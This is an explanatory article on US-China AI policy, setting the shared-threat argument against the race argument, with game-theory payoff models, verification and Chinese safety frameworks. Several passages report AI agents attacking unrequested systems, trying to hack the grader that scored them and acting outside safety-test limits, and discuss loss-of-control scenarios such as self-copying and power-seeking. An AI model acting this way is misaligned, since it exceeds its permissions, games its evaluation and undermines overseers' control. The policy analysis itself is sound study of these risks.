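# Dangerous AI as a shared threat to the United States and China

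## What does it mean to call dangerous AI a shared threat?

American and Chinese companies lead the world by a wide margin in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Politicians, executives and campaigners in the United States draw two lessons from this. The shared-threat message is that dangerous AI would harm both the United States and China, so both gain from limiting it together. The race message is that the main danger is the other country getting the most capable AI first.

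Members of the same administration can describe AI as a shared threat and as a contest in the same month. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, spoke on television of "avoiding shared risks" with China. Earlier that month, before his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

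Trump's line is a short version of an argument that The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes and criticises. In this argument, the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) wins, because it will use its lead strategically. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has made the case more carefully. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on a new scale and shift the balance of power among nations. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) named access to advanced chips and the tools for making them as the biggest controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) close the gap.

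The two messages rest on different assumptions about the technology. People who use the race message assume that a powerful AI system will do what its owner wants, so everything depends on who owns it. People who warn of AI escaping control assume that the owner may be unable to steer the system at all, in which case the owner's nationality matters much less. Many people have both worries, but the two lead to different policies. Those who mainly fear losing the race want to widen the American lead and keep chips from China, while those who mainly fear a common catastrophe want talks with Beijing and will accept some limits at home to get them.

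### The four claims

The shared-threat message packs an argument of four claims into a sentence:

1. Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.
2. The harm would reach both countries, whoever built the system.
3. Neither country can prevent it alone.
4. Both therefore gain from some joint limits.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes both in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). These are two insiders' judgements, and nobody knows how to measure such a probability.

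An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provides firmer evidence, though on a much smaller scale. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that the damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

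The most extreme harms from AI would, almost by definition, reach both countries. Analysts told ABC News that an extinction event would devastate China and the United States along with everyone else, though they disagreed about how likely one is. For smaller harms, the claim that both countries would suffer needs more argument. A botnet that spread across the whole internet would hit both. But if an AI failure shut down one country's power grid, it would hurt the other country mainly through trade, and some of the other country's officials might not regret it.

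The idea of a shared threat depends mainly on the claim that neither country can prevent the harm alone. Without that claim, Washington could take the danger seriously and deal with it at home. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defends the claim in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would fall behind before it had finished unless China slowed too. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown at home could probably make the risk very small. On that reading, the two largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether the United States needs China's cooperation. Smith adds the condition that China must be "properly scared" as well.

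Proposed joint limits range widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats Pause AI as the most extreme campaign group of its kind. The group wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Bessent proposed only that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state (see the next section). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave ABC News the more usual view among analysts: both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

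Limits of any size have to be worked out in talks. Track I talks are between governments, like those between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track II talks include only private experts.

### Three dangers under one name

People who call dangerous AI a shared threat often have different dangers in mind. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Another is misuse, in which people use AI to do serious harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. A third is accidental war between the American and Chinese militaries, in which AI speeds up or confuses decisions that officers would otherwise have made slowly. The two countries do not share these dangers to the same degree.

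Loss of control is the most fully shared danger. A laboratory in either country could cause it, neither government wants it, and a bad enough case would harm everyone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said in an Associated Press story republished by ABC News that China is paying growing attention to the risk, and that it would be "a mistake to dismiss the entire safety debate as geopolitical competition". But officials who think the danger is remote will not feel that they share it. The two countries are also not equally likely to cause it. Amodei is alarmed about AI systems that help build their successors, and the companies where he sees this happening are American, including his own. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably reply that the Americans should slow down first.

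Misuse of AI is a shared threat when the person responsible is an enemy of both countries or does not care who is harmed. Biological weapons are the clearest case, since epidemics spread across borders. In *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, urged the two presidents to start work on AI and bioweapons on the day they met.

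Cyberattacks are harder to classify as a shared threat. Both governments worry about AI-aided attacks on critical infrastructure, and Sun said that Chinese governance documents list finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as exposed. If a criminal gang uses an AI model to attack a power grid, both countries have reason to want the gang stopped. But if one country's military uses the same model against the other's grid, only the country under attack is threatened, which is what people who use the race message fear. An agreement against "AI cyberattacks" would have to distinguish criminal attacks from military ones, and both governments would want to keep their own tools.

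Accidental war is a shared threat in a different sense. Neither military wants to fight by mistake, and both countries would suffer. But the danger exists only because the two are rivals, whereas a rogue AI system or an engineered plague would threaten them even if they were allies. Accidental war also does not require very advanced AI, since a faulty warning system could be enough to cause it. It therefore has different remedies. One is rules that keep people in charge of weapons, such as the understanding on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in 2024. The other is confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as a hotline, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without requiring anyone to disarm. Sun listed the AI risks that could harm both countries and might come up at the 2026 summit. They ranged from cyberattacks and biological misuse to major model failures and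 loss of human control, but did not include accidental war.

The AI race could also lead to a deliberate war. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent, according to a 2025 FP Analytics report cited by the debate teacher Stefan Bauschard in *The Race to What?* (2026). RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, likewise debates whether the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one. Critics of the race message like this argument because it makes the race itself the source of the danger.

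The dangers should be considered separately because agreement on one does not mean agreement on another. Amodei told CBS News that a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons was possible, since "Even the Chinese don't want that". The journalist Alex Shultz, who reports the remark in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), complains that Amodei would concede nothing more.

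### Why advocates choose this frame

Framing means giving different reasons for the same policy. For example, an official could defend Bessent's proposed notification mechanism as protection for American power stations, as a step towards friendlier relations with Beijing, or as a duty to humanity. A voter who likes one of these reasons may be put off by another.

Advocates of the shared-threat message present cooperation as something the United States does for its own safety. They hope this will appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, because people can support it without trusting China or liking its government. Hawks can use the message too. Amodei told CBS News that he holds "a hawkish position on China", but he still proposes coordination with Beijing. Advocates rely on verification in place of trust, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Amodei's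 proposal makes verification a condition, and governments that distrusted each other have signed arms treaties on the same basis.

Few speakers use the shared-threat frame by itself, and combining it with hostile descriptions of China may weaken it. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objects that Amodei asks for collaboration with China while calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The evidence is thin because the letter does not identify the study, and the adviser admits that the study concerned the public, not the leaders who decide. The worry is still reasonable, because a listener who hears in one speech that China is a menace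 and that America must make a deal with it may remember only the first claim.

### Amodei and Altman in September 2026

Two statements from that month combine these messages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with employee-like access, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

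Most of the warnings in the essay do not concern countries. When Amodei writes that self-improving AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", he is making only the claim about catastrophe. He comes closest to the full shared-threat message in the third step, but he hedges it by saying that governments should coordinate "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei's concern about the race with China limits how much slowing he will accept. He says American companies should slow down only by an amount "limited by the lead" they hold over the CCP, in words Shultz quotes, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He also says he agrees with Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". Bessent spoke of "common threats" eight days later. Amodei asked Washington to stop sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them.

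Amodei combines the shared-threat and race messages in one sentence, which Bauschard quotes in full. He writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what people intend). This is the shared-threat claim that harm reaches everyone, no matter who built the system. Amodei takes it as a reason to stay ahead of China, while Lifland takes it as a reason to seek a deal. Amodei then adds the race message that even if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies".

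Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's fearing AI that escapes human control while assuming that China's AI will obey its government. This is not quite fair, because the phrase "even if they avoid those risks" allows for both possibilities. A weaker point in Amodei's argument is his assumption that American companies are "carefully preventing" what Chinese companies will not. Shultz calls this untrue and points to OpenAI, which had just admitted to six more cases of "concerning" behaviour by its models. If American developers cannot control their systems either, an American lead offers little protection against loss of control.

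On the day the essay came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In a longer post overnight on 13–14 September, he wrote that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that it now prepares "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*).

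Altman relied far less on the race message. His best-known sentence, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", rejects the race as an excuse but doesn't mention a danger to China. The pressure it refers to could come from rival American companies or from abroad. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) chose the second reading in *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止* (2026), where the sentence refers to the competitive pressure that the United States faces and adds that AI's capabilities must not outpace the ability to align and monitor it. According to the same report, Altman said that companies need Washington's help with international coordination, which is close to the claim that no country can manage alone.

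Sam Altman declared OpenAI to be "unapologetically on Team Humanity", as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, and named two fears, losing control of AI and the concentration of power in a few hands. This is the broadest form of the shared-threat message, because it puts all people on one side and mentions neither country. But Altman also gave a national reason for slowing down. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that it would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly.

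*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the race message in Amodei's essay by calling it "further proof" that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected more specifically that Amodei asks for restrictions meant to slow China down while accepting, in the same essay, that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation.

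Neither executive has settled on one message since. In October, Altman argued that the benefits of AI justify accepting some risks and pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development (Revell, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, 2026). On 30 November, he called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most tasks, may surpass humans (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). The same day, Amodei combined both messages when he restated his third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

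## Does a shared danger give rivals a reason to cooperate?

Two governments can agree that uncontrolled AI would ruin them both and still keep developing AI, because each fears being the only one to slow down. The danger alone therefore does not show that both countries would gain from joint limits. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps identify when a shared danger gives each side a reason to hold back.

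### Caution or speed

Suppose each government can either be cautious, developing AI more slowly and doing more safety work, or prioritize speed. Neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a government, counting everything it cares about.

| | China is cautious | China speeds |
|---|---|---|
| The US is cautious | 4 each | 0 for the US, x for China |
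| The US speeds | x for the US, 0 for China | 1 each |

Take Washington's position (Beijing's is the same). Let p be the chance that China is cautious. If the United States is cautious too, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so on average it gets 4p. If it speeds, it gets x with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages xp + (1 − p). Caution is the better choice when 4p is larger than xp + 1 − p. For any x below 5, that comes to

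p > 1/(5 − x).

With x = 3, Washington should be cautious if it puts p, the chance of Chinese caution, above 1/2. At 60 per cent, for instance, caution is worth 2.4 and speed 2.2. With x = 2, the threshold falls to 1/3, so caution can be the better choice even if China is more likely than not to speed. With x = 5, speed is better by one point whatever the value of p, because caution is worth 4p and speed 4p + 1.

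Caution stops being worthwhile before x gets that high. At x = 4 the required chance reaches 1, so even a government certain of its rival's caution would gain nothing by matching it. Above 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by speeding whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Below 4 it is a trust dilemma, which some writers call a stag hunt or a coordination game. Mutual caution and a mutual race are then both stable, because neither side would gain by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Martin and Kelly's claim that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state therefore holds only when x is below 4, and only for a government that expects enough restraint from the other side.

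### Lowering x

People who spread the shared-threat message want each government to believe that a country that won the race alone would still be in danger from the AI it had built.

Suppose that winning alone is worth 6 if the government keeps control of the AI and −14 if it loses control. If q is the chance of losing control, the expected value of winning alone is x = 6(1 − q) − 14q, or 6 − 20q. A government that puts q at 5 per cent gets x = 5 and speeds no matter what. At 10 per cent x is 4, at 15 per cent it is 3, and at 20 per cent it is 2. A fairly small increase in a government's estimate of the danger can make an agreement possible.

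Those figures are invented, but a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains the general rule. Let W be how much better victory is than a mutual pause, and D how much worse doom is. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is only as bad as victory is good, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. (In the example above, victory adds 2 to the 4 that each side gets from mutual caution, and loss of control takes away 18.)

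The message that whoever wins the AI race wins overall pushes x the other way, because people who repeat it are telling the government to put a high value on coming first.

Persuading governments that x is low may not be enough to end the race. Even at x = 0, a government that puts the chance of its rival's caution below 1/5 should speed, because racing together is worth 1 and being left behind is worth 0. To remove the incentive to race altogether, advocates would also have to convince each side that racing together is as bad as being left behind. The risk of losing control supports that argument too, since it also makes a joint race dangerous. If the payoff from a joint race fell from 1 to 0.5, the required chance of the rival's caution at x = 3 would drop from 1/2 to 1/3.

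Both governments have to be convinced, so a campaign that persuades only Americans will not produce an agreement. If Washington thinks x is 2 while Beijing thinks it is 5, Beijing will speed, and Washington, if it knows this, will speed too.

### What the game leaves out

Governments have more than two options. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries build, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. Caution is also a matter of degree, and a company can do a good deal of safety work without stopping development.

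The game has only one move, whereas real governments revise their policies every year and can punish each other for breaking promises. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose again and again until one of them builds AGI, which ends the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if cautious development brings good returns in the meantime. On that reasoning, promises would become harder to keep as AGI came to seem close, because less time would remain to punish cheating.

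Repeating the game does not always help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a one-shot game in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play made the rivalry worse, as did the chance of "wonder weapons" or of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions that could support cooperation appeared only when Root added existential and systemic risks that build up over time. The two RAND papers reach different conclusions about repetition, but in both, cooperation depends on how much danger the two sides share.

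Companies, parties and leaders within a country can also have interests that differ from the country's. In the United States, companies build AI, and each may fear its American rivals more than it fears China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, so a ruling party may choose what helps it in the short term over what is rational for the country. Leaders have personal stakes too. One reader of the forum post pointed out that getting superintelligence soon might let a person in power live almost forever instead of dying of old age.

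### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Some of the best-known writing on AI rivalry is in effect an argument about the size of x. The early formal work came before the present contest with China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, and the winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The teams also feel some degree of "enmity", from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

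In the formulas, skill and safety both range from 0 to 1. If two teams are fully hostile and neither knows how skilled either team is, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent, and with two teams that are only half as hostile it is zero. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's skill, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival takes less care over safety.

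The result on enmity supports the case for talks, since it means that hostility is itself a cause of the danger. The result on information complicates that case, because talks and inspections can reveal how close a rival is, and a government that learned this might decide to hurry. Inspectors can avoid some of this risk by checking whether a country has kept a particular promise without measuring how good its models are.

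*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is foolish even on the assumptions used to justify it. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over nuclear-armed states. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. An AI able to overwhelm any army would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Gaining such a lead would probably require very rapid progress, which is when control is hardest. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power at home, which would threaten the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

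Katzke and Futerman assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 1/9. The payoffs are assumptions, so they prove nothing by themselves. The argument depends on the premise that AI would bring a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a large but ordinary advantage, like the one computers brought, can reject the conclusion, but also has less reason to treat the race as a matter of survival.

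Abraham and colleagues leave the question open, but find that the answer depends on whether a country gains more from speeding than it loses from the added danger. Suppose that speeding alone raises a country's chance of getting AGI first from 50 to 80 per cent, and that coming first is worth 10 points more than coming second. Speeding then gains the country 3 points on average. If the danger that speeding creates for everyone lowers the country's own expected payoff by less than 3 points, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, the countries can agree on caution and have no reason to break the agreement. Even then, Abraham and colleagues think the countries will get stuck in a race unless they agree on how large the risk is and can check on each other.

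A government might also understand the danger and take the risk anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. They put much of their hope in deterrence, in which each power would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop such a bid, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

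In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2023), Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued that the United States and China should negotiate limits on AI. Kissinger had earlier negotiated nuclear arms limits with the Soviet Union.

### "China would cheat"

Many Americans distrust China's promises, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt American ones. In a trust dilemma, a country that believes the other side is holding back on dangerous AI does better by holding back too. But if a country would gain more by cheating while the other holds back, each side would cheat on an unmonitored deal, so the agreement would need verification.

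Verification can deter cheating without catching every case. Suppose x is 5 and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret project early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that cheats then gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3, which is less than the 4 it would have had by keeping its word. Its rival is also better off, because half the time it finds out soon enough to get 1 instead of 0. Caution is now the better choice when p is above 1/3, whereas without inspections it never was. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less reliable the inspections have to be.

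Whether inspectors could manage even that depends on what they are looking for. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove that a country is keeping its word without exposing its other military secrets. A treaty covering all AI would fail this test, because armies and hospitals use much the same systems. A treaty limited to superintelligence projects might pass, since for now such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and mechanisms built into the chips could provide further checks.

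Verification is difficult in practice. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that methods for verifying how a country uses its chips are still at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering. An inspector in a data centre might also learn about its security systems. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then watching the big data centres will no longer be enough.

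Verification therefore looks feasible, at least for some years, for a limit on new giant data centres or the very largest training runs. It looks much weaker for promises about what a company does inside its existing data centres. This gap is serious because the work that alarms Amodei most, AI systems helping to build their successors, could happen there without any visible change outside.

### Other objections

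Critics also worry that cooperation leaks know-how. Bucknall and colleagues divide this worry into four risks: joint work might make everyone's AI more powerful, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets about things other than AI (such as the power grid), or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw. They then compare four kinds of safety research.

Work on verification methods and shared protocols (written procedures and standards) is safer than other kinds of cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and a verification method can confirm a claim about an AI system without improving the system. Shared computing infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. Joint evaluation of models is risky in places because testers use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to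 improve its own models.

The objection is a good reason to choose topics carefully, but it doesn't justify refusing all contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' main foreign partner on AI safety papers.

In the game, successful joint safety research can weaken the reason for restraint, because it makes a lone winner less likely to lose control and so raises x. In the example above, cutting the chance of losing control from 15 to 5 per cent would raise x from 3 to 5 and remove that reason entirely. The world would still be safer from loss of control, but the countries would be freer to race for power.

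A harder objection is that governments care more about relative power than about absolute safety, so an outcome that is good for both countries may not appeal to them. Suppose that each government subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual caution is now worth only 2 to each, while speeding alone with x = 3 is still worth 3 because the rival gets nothing, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Mutual caution would still be stable with x = 1, so governments like these will cooperate only if the shared danger is a good deal worse.

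Katzke and Futerman show that even a government that cares only about survival might risk building superintelligence. Suppose Washington believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if Washington does not. If Washington also regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

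As that example shows, even a government obsessed with relative power has to consider what its rival will do, and a credible agreement changes what it can expect. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win a race and that it might not be the United States. They also doubt that the US government is acting as if it were in a race for survival, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China. These arguments will not persuade an official who would really rather die than live under communism. How far they persuade other officials depends on how much those officials value relative power over survival.

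The argument also depends on what leaders believe, and many of them doubt the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. The forum post is more hopeful, because most heads of leading Western AI companies have said that AI takeover is a real concern, and Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. But it is governments that would have to agree to the treaty, not the people who run these companies.

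The events of summer 2026 may do more to change officials' minds than any estimate. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Incidents at companies in both countries make it harder for either government to say that only the other's AI is unsafe. But these incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, and a sceptical official could conclude that each company just needs better security, which requires no treaty. Beijing would also have to draw the right lesson from them (see the next section).

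Finally, talks might let the side that is behind catch up. Roussel and colleagues have modelled this fear. In their model, each country either pauses or races, and if a country that races wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. For equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, a mutual pause in the model becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each country would pause even if the other raced.

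Cooperation becomes harder when one country is ahead. In one example, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries behaved alike, and catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and wants to do so safely. The country behind races, because the leader's caution gives it its best chance of winning. It will not join the pause until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion", and it is very close to what American hawks expect from China. The finding carries some extra weight because two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and would have preferred that this case not arise.

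The leader can, however, make its own restraint depend on verified restraint by the other side instead of pausing first. It can also limit any slowdown to the size of its lead, as Amodei proposes. A mutual cap on how capable models may become would let the country behind keep advancing until it reached the cap. A freeze at present levels would preserve the gap, so Beijing would have little reason to sign it. Refusing to talk does not protect the lead if spies can steal a model or the research behind it. Some steps that governments might discuss would not slow anyone down.

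### From a warning line to a pause

Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. One way to compare proposals is by the trust they need, meaning how much a country would lose if the other broke its word, and how late it would find out. The five common proposals below are ordered roughly from least to most trust needed.

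1. An incident channel, by which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. If the other side reports nothing, a country is hardly worse off than it was without the channel. The two governments do need a common definition of an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues count among the protocols that rivals can safely write together. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up such a channel. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) points out its weakness: it only comes into use after something has gone wrong, so the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

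2. Shared testing methods. Each country can run the tests on its own models and keep the results. The trust required depends on the subject. Tests for false or biased answers give away little, whereas a test of whether AI could attack a power grid may require details of the grid.

3. Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. Neither government gives up an advantage over the other, and both want the same result. But each has to rely on the other to police its own companies, and one lapse could be enough. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back.

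4. Agreed red lines, such as never letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or never letting a system copy and improve itself without human approval. These promises cost little to make and are hard to check, and a breach might stay hidden until a crisis. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to the first, especially a weaker one that was losing ground, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

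5. A verified pause in frontier development. Inspection replaces some of the trust in the rival, but then each government has to trust the inspection. A country that missed a breach could lose its lead for good, and it would have stopped some of its most valuable companies from building better models in the meantime.

The order is not exact, since a narrow red line that inspectors could check would need less trust than a broad promise about terrorists. But the general pattern is discouraging for people whose main fear is loss of control, because an incident channel does very little to prevent it and a pause might do a lot. Advocates hope that the easy steps lead to the hard ones. The game gives this hope some support, because a government that sees its rival keep small promises has reason to raise p. Katzke and Futerman likewise suggest that the main job of a verification system may be to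 create initial trust that grows as both sides observe the treaty. However, a rival could also keep small promises because they require no sacrifice, in which case they reveal little about how it would behave during a pause.

Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about joint safety research, which might succeed even if every attempt to limit AI failed. If the research succeeded, whichever country deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

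### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of avoiding an accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

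The case fits the shared-threat message well in one respect. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile, so the United States had reason to help the Soviet Union control its own weapons. It could do so without a treaty or inspections, and without liking or trusting the Soviet government. Similarly, an American company that found a reliable way to stop AI agents from breaking out of their test environments would have reason to want Chinese companies to use it.

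The comparison is weaker in other respects. Safety methods can make AI more capable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It was meant to make models behave better but also improved their performance. The Americans also had a working lock to share, while nobody yet has a dependable way to control superintelligence. A misaligned AI might try to get around its controls, which a bomb cannot do. Finally, governments owned the weapons and could decide to share the lock designs, but most of today's AI methods belong to competing companies.

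Sharing the locks also did not slow the arms race. Both countries kept building better weapons, and the Soviet arsenal grew for another two decades. The precedent is encouraging for cooperation on the safety of weapons that each side intends to keep, but much less so for people who want the two countries to stop building.

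## Does China's government describe the same danger?

Any agreement would require China's government to fear losing control of AI too. Chinese officials first set out that fear in detail in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

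### The official texts

TC260 has revised the framework every September since. In version 2.0, released in 2025, the drafters imagined AI making a sudden "leap" in intelligence and then seeking power, and they added a principle on preventing loss of control. They proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

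The same version covers catastrophic misuse. The drafters warned that terrorists might use AI systems to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and asked developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. The phrase "loss of control over knowledge" in the official English translation can mislead, because here people would do the harm, using AI that obeys them.

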